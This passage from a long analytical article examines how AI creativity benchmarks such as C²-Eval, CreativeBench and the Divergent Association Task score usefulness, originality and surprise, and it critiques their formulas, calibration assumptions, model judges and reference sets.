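C = sum of the confidence in correct answers ÷ max(1, number of correct answers)

and S = 1 − C. The "max" prevents division by zero. With no correct answers the sum is 0 and the divisor is 1, so C is 0 and S is 1, the highest possible surprise. Such a model would score 0 for usefulness, 0 for originality and 100 for surprise, which averages 33.3. That is slightly more than the 32.9 that the model DeepSeek R1 earned on TriviaQA by getting 87% of its answers right. The formula by Simonton would give it zero.

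The paper mentions no exception for this case, but the published results suggest that the released code contains one. Llama 3.2 11B, the weakest model on the image questions, got 25.9% of its answers right and a surprise score of only 4.1. If a model's score is the plain average over all questions, and every question without a right answer counted as 100, such questions could make up at most 4.1% of the total. The model would then have answered about 96% of the questions correctly at least once, even though three quarters of its answers were wrong. This could happen with a great many attempts per question, but it seems more likely that the code leaves out the questions without a right answer. If so, the printed formula did not produce the published scores, and each model's surprise score covers a different set of questions, the ones it could answer.

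### What the originality score counts

The cluster count comes from *Shakespearean Sparks*, an earlier paper by three of the same researchers (He, Zhang and Cheng, 2025). They wanted to know whether models that give more varied answers also make more mistakes. They took trivia and search-engine questions with at least three correct answers, put each one to four Llama models 50 times, and counted the clusters among the correct responses. When they let the models choose words more randomly, the numbers of clusters and errors both increased. *Shakespearean Sparks* uses the cluster count to measure creativity as a whole, while C²-Eval uses it only for originality.

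A cluster count measures how many different answers a model gives, while Simonton's originality measures how unlikely each answer was. Suppose one model solves a programming problem five times by a method that no programmer has ever used, and another solves it by five textbook methods. The first gets one cluster and the second gets five, so C²-Eval rates the textbook answers as more original. The count is closer to the flexibility score in Guilford's tests.

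The count also depends on how many right answers a question has. Originality scores on TriviaQA range from 5.0 to 21.8, probably because most trivia questions have only one right answer. The accepted alternatives are often different names for the same thing, such as Holland and the Netherlands, so a model that switches between names may gain a cluster without giving a different answer.

Originality scores are much higher on programming problems, ranging from 24.7 to 78.4, but the published prompt includes an instruction to choose an algorithm or coding style distinct from "all previous attempts", with suggestions such as replacing brute force with hashing. Some of the difference between models may therefore come from how well they follow instructions.

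Usefulness departs from the theory in a similar way. Simonton assigns u to each idea separately, so Switzerland, Belgium and Luxembourg each have a u of 1. C²-Eval scores usefulness across the whole set of answers, to measure how reliably a model answers correctly. A model that solves a very hard problem once in five attempts scores 20, even if that one solution is perfect.

### Stated confidence as a measure of surprise

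The idea behind C²-Eval's surprise score is sensible enough. A correct answer is unexpected for a model that rated it as probably wrong.

C²-Eval's formula for surprise is close to the before-and-after definition that Tsao, Ting and Johnson (2019) proposed. They illustrate it with a hunt for a treasure in one of six bins. Hunters who find the treasure in the bin where they expected it learn little, while hunters who find it in a bin they had little hope for get the treasure and learn something as well. For a correct answer in C²-Eval, the later estimate is 1 and the earlier estimate is the stated confidence. The change is therefore 1 minus the confidence, which is C²-Eval's formula. The formula omits only the definition's term for the uncertainty of the earlier estimate.

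However, C²-Eval measures the model's confidence too late, after the answer exists. In *Scientific Creativity*, v refers to knowledge from before the idea occurs. If the model has already checked its program, its confidence may reflect the result of that check rather than what it expected beforehand.

A model can also have low confidence for reasons unrelated to creativity. If it is unsure of the date of a battle but guesses correctly, it will get a high surprise score for an answer found in a standard encyclopedia.

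Asking beforehand is possible but has its own problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics. The model had to choose ones it thought it had at least an even chance of settling and state a probability for each. The researchers later removed 13, mostly because they were already solved or badly stated. The average stated probability for the remaining 87 was 0.617, and the model settled nine, or about 10%.

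Those nine successes show how much overconfidence can distort a surprise score. Judging from the average for each range of probabilities, the model had given them a chance of roughly 0.70, which would make S about 0.30. If it had stated the actual success rates for those ranges, S would have been about 0.80 for the same mathematics. The probabilities were still useful for ranking one model's attempts, because a solved conjecture had a higher one than an unsolved conjecture about 71% of the time. But C²-Eval also needs the probabilities themselves to be accurate.

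Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six models identical answers to multiple-choice questions, sometimes as the model's own reply and sometimes as part of the user's message. When the models stated their confidence as a percentage, it averaged 18 points higher for answers that appeared to be their own. The difference was 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 35 points for Qwen3 30B. C²-Eval asks models about their own answers, so this bias would lower the surprise score a lot for some models and very little for others.

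Models also use the confidence scale differently. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-sol gave almost all its answers a confidence between 90 and 100, while Anthropic's Fable 5 spread its answers out more. In one of the test's two settings, the answers in that range had an average confidence of 98.5 for GPT-5.6-sol and 94.5 for Fable 5. Subtracting from 100 gives a surprise of 1.5 for GPT-5.6-sol and 5.5 for Fable 5, nearly four times as much. Going by accuracy, Fable 5 should have had the lower surprise, since 95% of those answers were right, compared with 83% for GPT-5.6-sol.

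A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. Accuracy does not guarantee good calibration. When ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues tested 15 models in *ConfidenceBench* (2026), the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models are overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. A score of 1 minus confidence will then be too low on hard problems and too high on the easiest ones. This is a problem for a test of creativity, because a solution to a hard problem is more likely to deserve a high surprise score.

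C²-Eval's surprise scores seem to reflect both underconfidence and overconfidence. On the programming problems, Qwen3-235B got 91.2% of its answers right, and its surprise score of 22.8 implies an average confidence of about 77% in those correct answers. Gemma3-27B got only 61.1% right, but its surprise score of 6.6 implies an average confidence of about 93% in its correct answers. The simpler explanation is that Qwen3-235B was underconfident and Gemma3-27B was overconfident, though Qwen3-235B may instead have written less obvious programs.

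These differences can change a ranking. OpenAI's o4-mini came first on the image tasks with a combined score of 59.5, ahead of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 with 56.6. The two were about equally accurate on the image questions, at 73.0% and 70.0%, but o4-mini's surprise score was 36.2 and Claude's was 12.6. If o4-mini had stated its confidence as Claude did and also scored 12.6 for surprise, its combined score would have been 55.6, and Claude would have come first.

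Better calibration would not help much. A model that is always right and fully confident has a surprise of 0, so its creativity score on a convergent task can't go above 67. The same model could reach 100 by reporting zero confidence in every answer.

### How a model judge scores stories and ideas

For the divergent tasks, a model judge rates each output from 0 to 5 on each criterion and may use fractions. C²-Eval averages the ratings over several outputs and converts them to the scale from 0 to 100.

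The scoring guide for stories treats usefulness as coherence and good use of the prompt. A disjointed story gets at most 1, and a story needs "perfect logical flow" to get more than 4. Originality scores range from heavy reliance on clichés to highly imaginative developments. Surprise scores range from entirely predictable stories to those with several "aha" moments, and a story with twists only in the details gets 2 to 3. The definitions overlap somewhat, since "unexpected" ideas also count toward originality. All three scores depend on what the judge finds coherent, fresh or unexpected, so the surprise score measures something different here from what it measures on the convergent tasks, where it depends on the model's assessment of its own answer.

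The published story prompt reveals much of what the judge scores. It includes instructions to avoid clichés, prefer fresh imagery and "include one non-obvious turn that feels earned in hindsight". The last instruction is a fair description of Bruner's effective surprise, but it means that a high score partly shows that a model can be surprising when instructed to be.

He and colleagues also asked more than ten people to rate outputs, and they print three examples, each with two answers to the same prompt. GPT-5 judged the written story and the practical idea, and GPT-4o judged the picture story. In all three examples, the model judge and the human rater preferred the same answer on every criterion. But these comparisons were fairly easy, because each example paired a strong model with a much weaker one.

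The ratings differ by about 0.7 points on average. The largest difference is for Qwen3-235B's story about immortality, which got 3.6 for surprise from GPT-5 and 2.0 from the human rater, who "could finish it, just not with much excitement". The paper says the comparison demonstrates that model judges are robust. Six outputs can't demonstrate that, and the paper gives no agreement statistic, such as a correlation, for the rest.

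GPT-5's rating is sometimes more sensible than the human one. For the feather problem, GPT-4o-mini proposed picking up the last feathers with the tape, although the problem states that the tape can't do this. GPT-5 took this into account and gave the idea 2.0 for usefulness, while the human rater wrote that it works and gave it 3.5.

### The results

The table gives the creativity scores of eight of the 13 models on the text tasks. The combined score is the average of the other four columns. The number in a Qwen model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

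| Model | Trivia | Programming | Stories | Ideas | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 36.1 | 64.1 | 84.6 | 48.4 | 58.3 |
| o4-mini | 37.3 | 58.9 | 77.2 | 57.4 | 57.7 |
| QwQ-32B | 37.3 | 56.4 | 77.9 | 45.5 | 54.3 |
| Claude 3.7 | 37.3 | 49.9 | 71.1 | 43.1 | 50.3 |
| GPT-4o | 35.8 | 47.4 | 55.4 | 33.5 | 43.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 29.7 | 37.5 | 48.8 | 25.7 | 35.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 30.0 | 38.4 | 47.5 | 25.1 | 35.3 |
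| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.7 | 26.1 | 48.7 | 23.9 | 31.9 |

Newer models have superseded all of these, so the ranking is mainly of historical interest. The gap between the top two was too small to mean much. The paper defines the creativity score as the average of the three criterion scores. This holds for trivia, programming and stories, but not for ideas, where Qwen3-235B's criterion scores average 42.7 and its published creativity score is 48.4. Under the scoring guide for stories, the judge also gives an "overall" mark that is not a simple average, and He and colleagues may have used a similar mark for ideas. With plain averages throughout, the combined scores would be 56.9 for Qwen3-235B and 56.7 for o4-mini.

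He et al. conclude that larger models are not always more creative. Among the Qwen2.5 models, going from 7 to 72 billion parameters raises the combined score by only 3.4 points, and the 32-billion model does as well as the largest. But the largest model is right far more often. On trivia, it scores 22.7 points higher than the smallest for usefulness, but 6.0 lower for originality and 12.8 lower for surprise, so its creativity score is barely higher. Much of the apparent lack of progress arises because the larger model is more confident in its correct answers.

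*CreativeBench* (2026) found that larger models become "more correct but less divergent", which is some independent evidence that size reduces variety. C²-Eval's programming scores only partly fit this finding. Within the Qwen2.5 family, originality rises from 30.0 for the smallest model to 49.4 for the 32-billion-parameter model, then falls to 43.4 for the largest. The rise doesn't necessarily mean that a model's ideas are more varied, because a model with more correct programs also has more programs that can differ from one another.

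Reasoning affects scores much more than size does. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before answering, scores 54.3, compared with 35.4 for Qwen2.5-32B, which is the same size but answers directly. The largest gain is on stories, where there is no correct answer to work out. Different training could explain part of the gap, but Qwen3-8B also did better on every criterion when He and colleagues switched its reasoning on. Even with reasoning, its combined score is 40.2, below GPT-4o's 43.0, so He and colleagues overstate the result when they say that reasoning models always score higher. *CreativeBench* found that reasoning mainly helps models explore within constraints and helps less with combining ideas.

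Models that score well on convergent tasks also tend to score well on divergent ones. Charts by He and colleagues show this relationship but don't quantify it. The published scores of the 13 text models have a correlation of about 0.85. Several of the models belong to the same family, so this is weaker evidence than 13 unrelated models would provide.

Finally, He and colleagues compared standard prompts with prompts that included explicit instructions to produce creative content. Every model they tested wrote higher-scoring stories with the creative prompt, as expected if the instructions match the judge's scoring criteria. Most models also improved on programming problems, but QwQ-32B got worse.

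They illustrate this with a problem about a string that starts as "a". Each step adds a copy of the whole string with every letter moved one place along the alphabet, so it grows to "ab", "abbc" and then "abbcbccd". The task is to find the letter at a given position. Without the creative instruction, QwQ-32B worked backwards by repeatedly halving the string, which takes about 30 steps for position one billion. With the instruction, it built the whole string, which would need more than a billion letters, and its program failed.

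He and colleagues explain that the instruction pushed the model toward "nonobvious constructions". But building the string is the most obvious method, because it carries out the steps in the problem. If the creative prompt was the published one, which asks for a method distinct from earlier attempts, the model may have used brute force because it differed from those attempts.

The successful program also prints the letter inside quotation marks, while the failed one prints it without them, a difference the paper doesn't discuss. Both methods find the correct letter, given enough time and memory. If the automatic test compares the output character by character, the missing quotation marks alone would have made the failed program fail.

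## How usefulness is measured

Simonton scores usefulness as the share of requirements an idea meets. For AI output, the source of those requirements depends on the task. A program has to pass tests, a household repair has to work with the tools at hand, a story has to suit its prompt, and a picture has to please its viewers. Evaluators call all of these usefulness, or something close to it, but they are measuring different things.

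### Correctness

Correctness is the easiest of the four to score. In C²-Eval, for example, a model's score is the share of its programs that pass all their tests.

A program can pass its tests even if nobody wants it. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by METR, an organization that tests the abilities of AI models, four maintainers of open-source software reviewed 296 AI-written code changes. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. They rejected about a third of the human-written changes that the projects had accepted, but even after an adjustment for their strictness, they would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected code was badly written, some damaged other parts of the software, and some didn't fix the problem. The models had only one attempt and no feedback, so many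 of these changes might have been acceptable after revision.

The tests can also be faulty. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark, are broken. Some tests check so little that incomplete programs pass. Others require details that the instructions never mention, so they reject working programs. Overly strict tests are the bigger problem for measuring creativity because they are usually based on one particular solution, so unusual solutions are the most likely to fail them.

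### Checking correctness first

On tasks with right answers, evaluators commonly check correctness first and score creativity only among the outputs that pass. He and colleagues describe this as the main practice. An early example is the work of Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Language Model Creativity*. They collected 199 easy problems from Codeforces, a website for programming contests, with 30 correct human solutions to each. GPT-4 solved each problem, and the researchers then banned one of the techniques it had used, such as a loop, and set the problem again, up to five times. They scored each program that a model wrote under these bans as

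score = passes the tests × obeys the bans × share of new techniques

A program's score is the product of three factors, which are whether it works, whether it obeys the bans, and the share of its techniques that are new. The first two are 1 or 0, and a technique is new if it appears in none of the 30 human solutions. A program that uses three techniques, one of them new, scores 1/3 if it works and obeys the bans, and 0 otherwise.

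GPT-4's results show why the check is needed. On average, 4.5% of the techniques in its programs were new when none were banned, and 15.3% were new when five were banned, so a score for novelty alone would have more than tripled. But only two of the 97 programs written under five bans passed the tests, and both used a banned technique, so the creativity score was 0.

The drawback of automatic tests is that they give no credit for a promising but unfinished idea. A program that tries a brilliant new method and gets one line wrong scores the same as gibberish, though a programmer would rather start from the first. In *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (2026), a study of how people program with the help of language models, human raters instead marked each solution correct, partially correct or incorrect, and the analysis of diversity covered the first two groups. A partially correct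 solution has a sound approach but mishandles an unusual case or a secondary step. METR also asked its maintainers how close each change was to being acceptable. The human-written changes averaged about 90%, although the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. Partial credit like this requires people to read the code, so it loses the main advantage of automatic tests.

When the check is strict, a creativity score can also measure little more than correctness. *CreativeBench* multiplies correctness by a novelty score from 0 to 3. On problems that combine code from different fields, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 0.509 for creativity and Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.168. Their average novelty was almost the same, at 1.64 and 1.56. Gemini's creativity score was three times as high mainly because 36.4% of its programs were correct, compared with 9.2% of Qwen's.

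Some tasks have right answers but no automatic tests. For one such task, *CreativityPrism* (2025) uses a single model, Claude 3 Sonnet, to judge whether a solution is correct. If the model wrongly rejects an unusual solution, the solution gets no credit for originality.

### Feasibility under constraints

C²-Eval borrows its MacGyver problems from *MacGyver* (Tian, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023). Human evaluators read a written plan and a list of the available tools, then judge whether the plan would work. They sort plans for solvable problems into efficient, inefficient and infeasible. An efficient plan has no unnecessary steps and probably could not be done with less labor. On the 1,306 solvable problems, GPT-4 gave an efficient plan 18.9% of the time and an infeasible one 37.5% of the time. Newer models have replaced GPT-4, but the scoring method is still in use.

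Another 377 problems have no solution, and the right response is to recognize this and explain why. That response is useful, but hardly creative.

This measurement is weak because nobody carries out the plans. The raters have to imagine what would happen, and they can miss problems. One rater accepted C²-Eval's plan to pick up feathers with tape that was too weak. It was sometimes unclear whether a problem even had a solution. Three people checked each problem, and their agreement was 0.67 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The efficiency rule also penalizes roundabout plans, even ingenious ones.

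*Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) uses a model judge to score solutions to the same kind of problem from 1 to 10 on feasibility, making do with the listed items, and unconventional thinking. The scoring guide describes all three scales in the same words. Scores of 1 to 3 mean "hallucinatory/boring", 4 to 6 mean workable but basic, and 7 to 10 mean ingenious and viable. A judge that follows this guide can't give a high feasibility score to a dull plan that is certain to work, so the feasibility score partly measures originality.

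### Fit to the prompt

Evaluators usually judge a story's usefulness by whether it is coherent and does what the prompt asked, since there are no tests for it to pass. C²-Eval scores the usefulness of stories this way, from 0 to 5. The Mazur Creative Writing benchmark has more concrete requirements. According to *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026), each prompt lists things the story must include, such as certain characters, objects and motives. Several model judges then answer about 18 questions on whether the story includes them and how good the storytelling is, and the final score is the average of their marks.

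*Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?* (2026) tests whether models can plan a picture in words. The model states its central idea and then describes the picture. The usefulness score depends mainly on whether the idea satisfies the brief, and a separate score measures how well the description supports a mental image. Because the two are scored separately, fluent prose is less likely to earn an unsuitable idea a high usefulness score.

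A story can fit its prompt perfectly and still be boring. Scoring for coherence can also penalize good writing, since a judge who deducts points for every contradiction will mark down a story whose narrator lies. *Thinking Outside the (Gray) Box* (2025) proposes an automatic score for the value of a text and tests it on poems and mathematics problems, but leaves the comparison with human judgment to later work.

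### Worth to an audience

Usefulness is hard to apply to art, because most paintings have no practical function. Researchers often use value or appropriateness instead, but each of these also has problems.

Value can cover anything people get from a picture, including pleasure, and an evaluator can estimate it from preference ratings or prices. But the score depends on the audience. Van Gogh's contemporaries, for example, valued his paintings much less than people do now. People also value art partly because it is new, so a score for value already includes some originality.

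Appropriateness is easier to check, because the evaluator only has to compare the picture with the request. But almost any competent landscape suits a request for a landscape, so a masterpiece gets the same score as an ordinary picture.

*A Creative Agent is Worth a 64-Token Template* (2026) evaluates generated images with three automatic scores. VQAScore measures appropriateness as the probability that a model answers "yes" when asked whether the image accurately reflects the prompt. PickScore predicts which image people would choose, and the paper presents it as capturing novelty and originality as well as visual appeal. If so, PickScore can't measure value separately from novelty. ImageReward comes from a model trained on human ratings, which *CREward* (2025) describes as covering fit to the prompt and fidelity. *CREward* also notes that an earlier attempt to measure novelty, value and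 surprise could compute only novelty for an individual output.

*VLM-Guided Adaptive Negative Prompting for Creative Generation* (2025) had 25 people compare pairs of images, collecting 3,200 responses. The prompts asked for things like a new type of fruit. Participants judged the images on novelty and "validity", meaning how clearly an image still belonged to the requested category. Simply asking an image generator for something new produced recognizable objects with little novelty. Two earlier methods produced more novelty but lost validity, while the paper's own method did well on both. Validity suits this task, but it partly conflicts with novelty by definition, because a fruit unlike any other is harder to recognize as a fruit.

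Some researchers leave usefulness out. In *Estimating Image Creativity*, Chhetri, Healey and Baghbanijam (2026) list value among the dimensions of creativity but choose novelty, surprise and arousal (emotional effect) as the ones that apply to images. Their automatic creativity scores were statistically equivalent to human ratings, but this is weak evidence that images don't need a usefulness criterion. When they chose images for the novelty ratings, they excluded any with low resolution, visible flaws or unclear subjects, so usefulness had little chance to affect the raters' judgments.

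### The Divergent Association Task

The Divergent Association Task, or DAT, is a creativity test that ignores appropriateness altogether. Jay Olson and colleagues published it in 2021 as a test for people, who have to name ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible. A program takes the first seven valid words, turns them into embeddings and calculates a distance for each of the 21 pairs:

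distance = 100 × (1 − cosine similarity)

The score is the average distance. It can range from 0 to 200, but is usually between 60 and 110.

In *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026) gave the DAT to 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The models answered 500 times at each of up to three temperatures, which control how randomly a model chooses its words. The researchers compared the results with two baselines they considered uncreative. For the first, they drew nouns at random from WordNet, a database of English words. For the second, they told the same models to maximize their DAT score.

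No model family scored higher than the random nouns at any temperature. Most but not all families scored higher when instructed to maximize the score than with the ordinary prompt. The random nouns are the stronger evidence against the test, because choosing words at random takes no creativity. The results from the instruction are less convincing because they came from the models under test, which may simply have understood the task better.

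Nakajima and colleagues then added a cue word. In their Conditional DAT, the ten nouns must differ as much as possible and also relate to the cue. For "unity", Gemini 2.0 Flash gave words such as "fragmentation", "harmony" and "coalition". The novelty score is the same as before, and each word also gets a score for its closeness to the cue:

appropriateness = 100 × (1 + cosine similarity to the cue)

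The test used 539 cues. A model qualified if its average appropriateness was higher than that of random nouns by a margin that chance would produce less than one time in a thousand. A qualifying model's creativity score was its average novelty.

Every model qualified at every temperature, so the requirement excluded none. It is easy to meet because it applies to a model's average rather than to each answer. A model could raise its novelty score by answering half the cues with random nouns and still qualify.

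Smaller, faster models such as GPT-4o mini generally scored higher for novelty. More advanced ones, such as GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, tended to stay closer to the cue and give less varied words. No family came first on both measures. Nakajima and colleagues suspect that training models to follow instructions and behave safely makes them more conservative. As evidence, they found that higher temperatures raised novelty in several small models but had little effect on Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout. They acknowledge that this does not establish the cause.

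Some of the trade-off is geometric. If two words each have a cosine similarity of 0.5 to the cue and are otherwise unrelated, their similarity to each other is 0.25, which gives a novelty of 75. If their similarity to the cue is 0.3, their novelty is 91. A model that stays closer to the cue will therefore tend to score lower on novelty, however it was trained.

The smaller models score as more creative largely because appropriateness earns no credit beyond the minimum. Nakajima and colleagues also measured how far each model improved on a straight-line trade-off between random words and the words most associated with the cue. The results were mixed, with a slight advantage for the advanced models. They also collected 99 lists from 11 people. The smaller models were closer to these people in novelty, while many advanced models kept to the cue more strictly than the people did. The sample is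 too small to show which models balance novelty and appropriateness more as people do.

Schapiro and colleagues confirm that the original DAT is easy to cheat. A simple algorithm that picks distant words scored 94.1, compared with averages of 78.4 for people and 81.1 for language models. The highest-scoring model, GPT-5.4, used "quasar" in 39 of its 40 answers. Yet the DAT predicted models' performance on creative writing benchmarks better than the study's three other tests, including the conditional version, which also measures appropriateness. The DAT can therefore still rank models that aren't cheating.

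## How originality is measured

Most measures of originality compare an output with a reference set, such as other people's answers or the text of the web, so whether an answer counts as original depends on which set the evaluator chooses. The Divergent Association Task instead measures how far apart a model's words are in meaning, without checking whether anybody else has given the same words.

The ant moat is original relative to the prompt because it has little to do with the usual purpose of a tin can. If a model suggests it in eight out of ten attempts, it is ordinary for that model. It may still appear only once among the answers of a hundred people, and compared with those it looks original. A web search might not find the model's exact sentence, but it would probably find the idea, which is old.

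### Distance from the prompt

The simplest measure is semantic distance, which compares the embeddings of two texts:

distance = 1 − cosine similarity

Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose "tin can" is (1, 0), "pencil holder" is (0.8, 0.6) and the ant moat is (0.6, 0.8). The cosine similarities to "tin can" are 0.8 for the pencil holder and 0.6 for the ant moat, and subtracting each from 1 gives distances of 0.2 and 0.4. A nonsensical answer such as "Thursday" might be (0, 1), which has a distance of 1 and so counts as the most original of the three. Any measure based only on distance has this problem, so evaluators need a separate check on usefulness.

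Originality can also be measured as distance from an earlier solution. *CreativeBench* compares a program that a model writes under a restriction with the one it wrote without the restriction. For problems that combine two fields, it compares the new program with the solutions that program draws on. It measures the distance between embeddings from a model trained on code, so superficial changes in syntax have little effect. However, the distance only reflects how much the program changed, so it is also large when a model replaces an eccentric program with the textbook method.

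Some researchers measure distances within a single output. In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had a model extract the five most distinct concepts from a text, then averaged the distances between all pairs. They tested this on 30 creative and 30 uncreative examples from each of three fields. Human stories scored slightly higher than AI-written ones (0.447 versus 0.421). But unconventional and conventional solutions to household problems both scored 0.402, and rejected research papers scored higher than accepted ones. A text can score high on this measure by mentioning unrelated things without having an original idea about any of them.

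### The model's other answers

An evaluator can also ask a model the same question several times and see how much the answers vary. NoveltyBench, a benchmark that *Thinking Outside the (Gray) Box* uses, collects ten answers to each prompt, groups the equivalent ones and counts the groups. C²-Eval's cluster count is similar but includes only correct answers.

Semantic entropy also takes the sizes of the groups into account. If P is the share of the probability that falls in a group, then

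semantic entropy = −(sum of P × ln P over all groups)

Suppose ten equally likely answers fall into groups of seven, two and one. The entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or 0.80. Groups of four, three and three give 1.09, although counting the groups gives three in both cases. Ten identical answers give 0, and ten different ones give 2.30, the maximum.

Researchers first used semantic entropy to detect made-up facts, because a model that gives a different answer every time probably doesn't know the right one. Tan, Choy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* that variety can instead be a sign of creativity when a task has many good answers. They tested models on 300 problems in each of three areas: the MacGyver household problems, research ideas and stories. Each model works through a problem step by step.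 At every step it proposes ten continuations, and a smaller language model groups together those that imply each other. The tested model then adds its most likely continuation to the solution. Its score is the average entropy over all the steps.

On the household problems, the 14 models scored between 1.96 and 2.19. With natural logarithms, this is equivalent to seven to nine equally likely ideas out of ten, so every model was close to the maximum and the differences were small. Larger and newer models did not score higher. Vicuna 7B, an old and weak model, tied for first with 2.19, while GPT-4o scored 2.08.

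The grouping is also imperfect. On 55 pairs of steps, the language model that does the grouping agreed with the majority of three people 78% of the time. If it puts two sentences with the same meaning in different groups, they count as two ideas and the entropy goes up. Entropy was still somewhat better than simpler measures at predicting which models people thought had the broader range of ideas. Its agreement with people's judgments was 0.56, compared with 0.49 for cosine similarity, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

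Tan and colleagues use a separate panel of three AI agents to judge whether the finished solutions fulfill the task. One agent focuses on the problem, one on the solution and one on the criterion, such as safety. They store their comments in a database, and each agent reads only the most relevant ones before its turn. This uses about 63% less text than an earlier method in which the agents reread the whole discussion. The panel then gives a yes-or-no verdict. With GPT-4o, its verdicts on household solutions matched the majority of five people 84.7% of the time. The five individuals matched that majority 80.0% to 84.7% of the time, even though each person's own vote counted toward it. With the smaller GPT-4o mini, the panel's agreement with the majority fell to 55.3%.

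The panel found 82% of GPT-4o's household solutions feasible but only 20% of Vicuna 7B's, and almost none of Vicuna's effective. Across models and tasks, entropy was only weakly related to task fulfillment. Tan and colleagues take this as evidence that entropy does not simply measure error. The weak relationship also means that high entropy is no evidence that the ideas work, so a separate check is needed. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the panel may reject an unusual solution because it is unfamiliar.

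A more basic limitation of both semantic entropy and C²-Eval's cluster count is that they compare a model's answers only with each other. A model that gives a variety of memorized solutions therefore scores higher than one that gives the same unprecedented solution every time.

### An agent's earlier attempts

AI agents often spend hours revising their solution to a problem, and an evaluator can ask whether each attempt is new compared with earlier ones. Bhushan, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Discover?*, studied this with ten competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best machine-learning program for a given dataset. In one competition, the task was to identify diseases from photographs of cassava leaves. The agents had eight hours and up to ten successful attempts per run.

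Three people rated 300 attempts from 0 to 4 for how much they differed from earlier attempts in the same run. Adjusting a setting counted as 0, and switching from a single model to a combination of several counted as 2. The researchers then compared these ratings with seven automatic metrics.

| Metric | What it measures | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Model judge (GPT-5) | Rating from 0 to 4, using the human raters' guide | 0.73 |
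| Nearest neighbor | Distance to the most similar earlier attempt | 0.64 |
| Centroid | Distance to the average of the earlier embeddings | 0.59 |
| Fuzzy concepts | How new the attempt's concepts are, allowing for near matches | 0.54 |
| New concepts | Share of concepts that no earlier attempt used | 0.51 |
| Mean | Average distance to all earlier attempts | 0.50 |
| Graph | Cost of linking the attempt to similar earlier ones | −0.33 |

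The formula for the nearest neighbor is

novelty = 1 − highest cosine similarity to any earlier attempt

Suppose an attempt has similarities of 0.95, 0.40 and 0.30 to three earlier ones. It is almost a copy of the first, so its nearest-neighbor score is only 0.05, but its mean distance is 0.45 because the other two attempts raise the average. This probably explains why the nearest-neighbor score matches human judgment better than the mean distance does.

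The two concept metrics start with a list of ideas that a model extracts from the attempt. If one idea out of four has not appeared before, the share of new concepts is 0.25. But a different name for an old technique also counts as new. The fuzzy version reduces this problem by using the distance d from each concept to the closest earlier one:

newness of a concept = 1 − exp(−(d ÷ 0.3)²)

A near synonym at a distance of 0.1 scores 0.11, and a concept at a distance of 0.5 scores 0.94. Both metrics depend on which concepts the model extracts. The graph metric correlates negatively because it adds to an attempt's score for every similar earlier attempt, so familiar attempts score highest.

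GPT-5 has a moderate advantage over measuring the distance to the nearest earlier attempt, and some of it may come from using the same guide as the people. A weaker judge, GPT-OSS-120B, reached only 0.54, which is worse than the distance measure.

Bhushan and colleagues used GPT-5 to judge novelty and found that both human competitors' and agents' attempts became less novel as a run went on. The agents settled on an approach sooner than the humans did. Settling on an approach isn't necessarily a fault, since a good method is worth improving. But changes in novelty from one attempt to the next had almost no relationship with changes in performance.

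### Other people's answers

To check whether a solution is new to people and not just to the model, an evaluator needs a collection of human solutions to compare it with. Programming suits this well because websites keep thousands of solutions to the same problem.

*CreativEval* (2024), an early measure for code, tests models on code for designing computer hardware. It adapts the four scores of older divergent thinking tests and compares whole solutions by how similar they are. GPT-3.5 ranked first. Lu and colleagues, whose Codeforces study banned techniques one by one, objected that such a similarity score is hard to interpret. They compared lists of techniques instead, so that readers can see exactly which techniques are supposed to be new.

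Novelty scores depend heavily on the reference set, as an example from Lu and colleagues shows. GPT-4 solved a problem with three techniques, and its program scored 1/3 for novelty because one of them, recursion, appeared in none of the 30 human solutions. Recursion, in which a procedure calls itself, is one of the oldest techniques in programming and a standard topic in introductory courses. Nobody had used it because the problem was among the easiest on the site and didn't need it. Lu and colleagues considered 30 solutions enough because people's solutions overlapped so much, but a common technique can easily look new when the reference solutions are so similar.

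The bans also affect what counts as originality. When loops are forbidden, recursion is the obvious substitute, so a model that uses it may only be doing what any programmer would do under the same rule. None of the 30 people had to follow that rule. The method is now mainly of historical interest, though *CreativityPrism* includes it among its tests.

Bhushan and colleagues used a much larger reference set of 877 to 3,747 public notebooks, or shared programs, for each Kaggle competition. A model first summarizes the human and AI code in the same way, so that differences in coding style matter less. An embedding search then finds the human solutions closest to the agent's, and GPT-5 rates the agent's approach against them from 0 to 4.

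GPT-5, working as an agent, averaged 1.42, while medal-winning human notebooks averaged 0.74 for gold, 0.52 for silver and 0.29 for bronze. GPT-5's approaches were more unusual than the winners', but only 21% of its runs performed well enough for a medal. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the people because they submitted these notebooks after the competitions had ended, when they could build on everyone else's work. Their solutions would naturally resemble the ones in the reference set.

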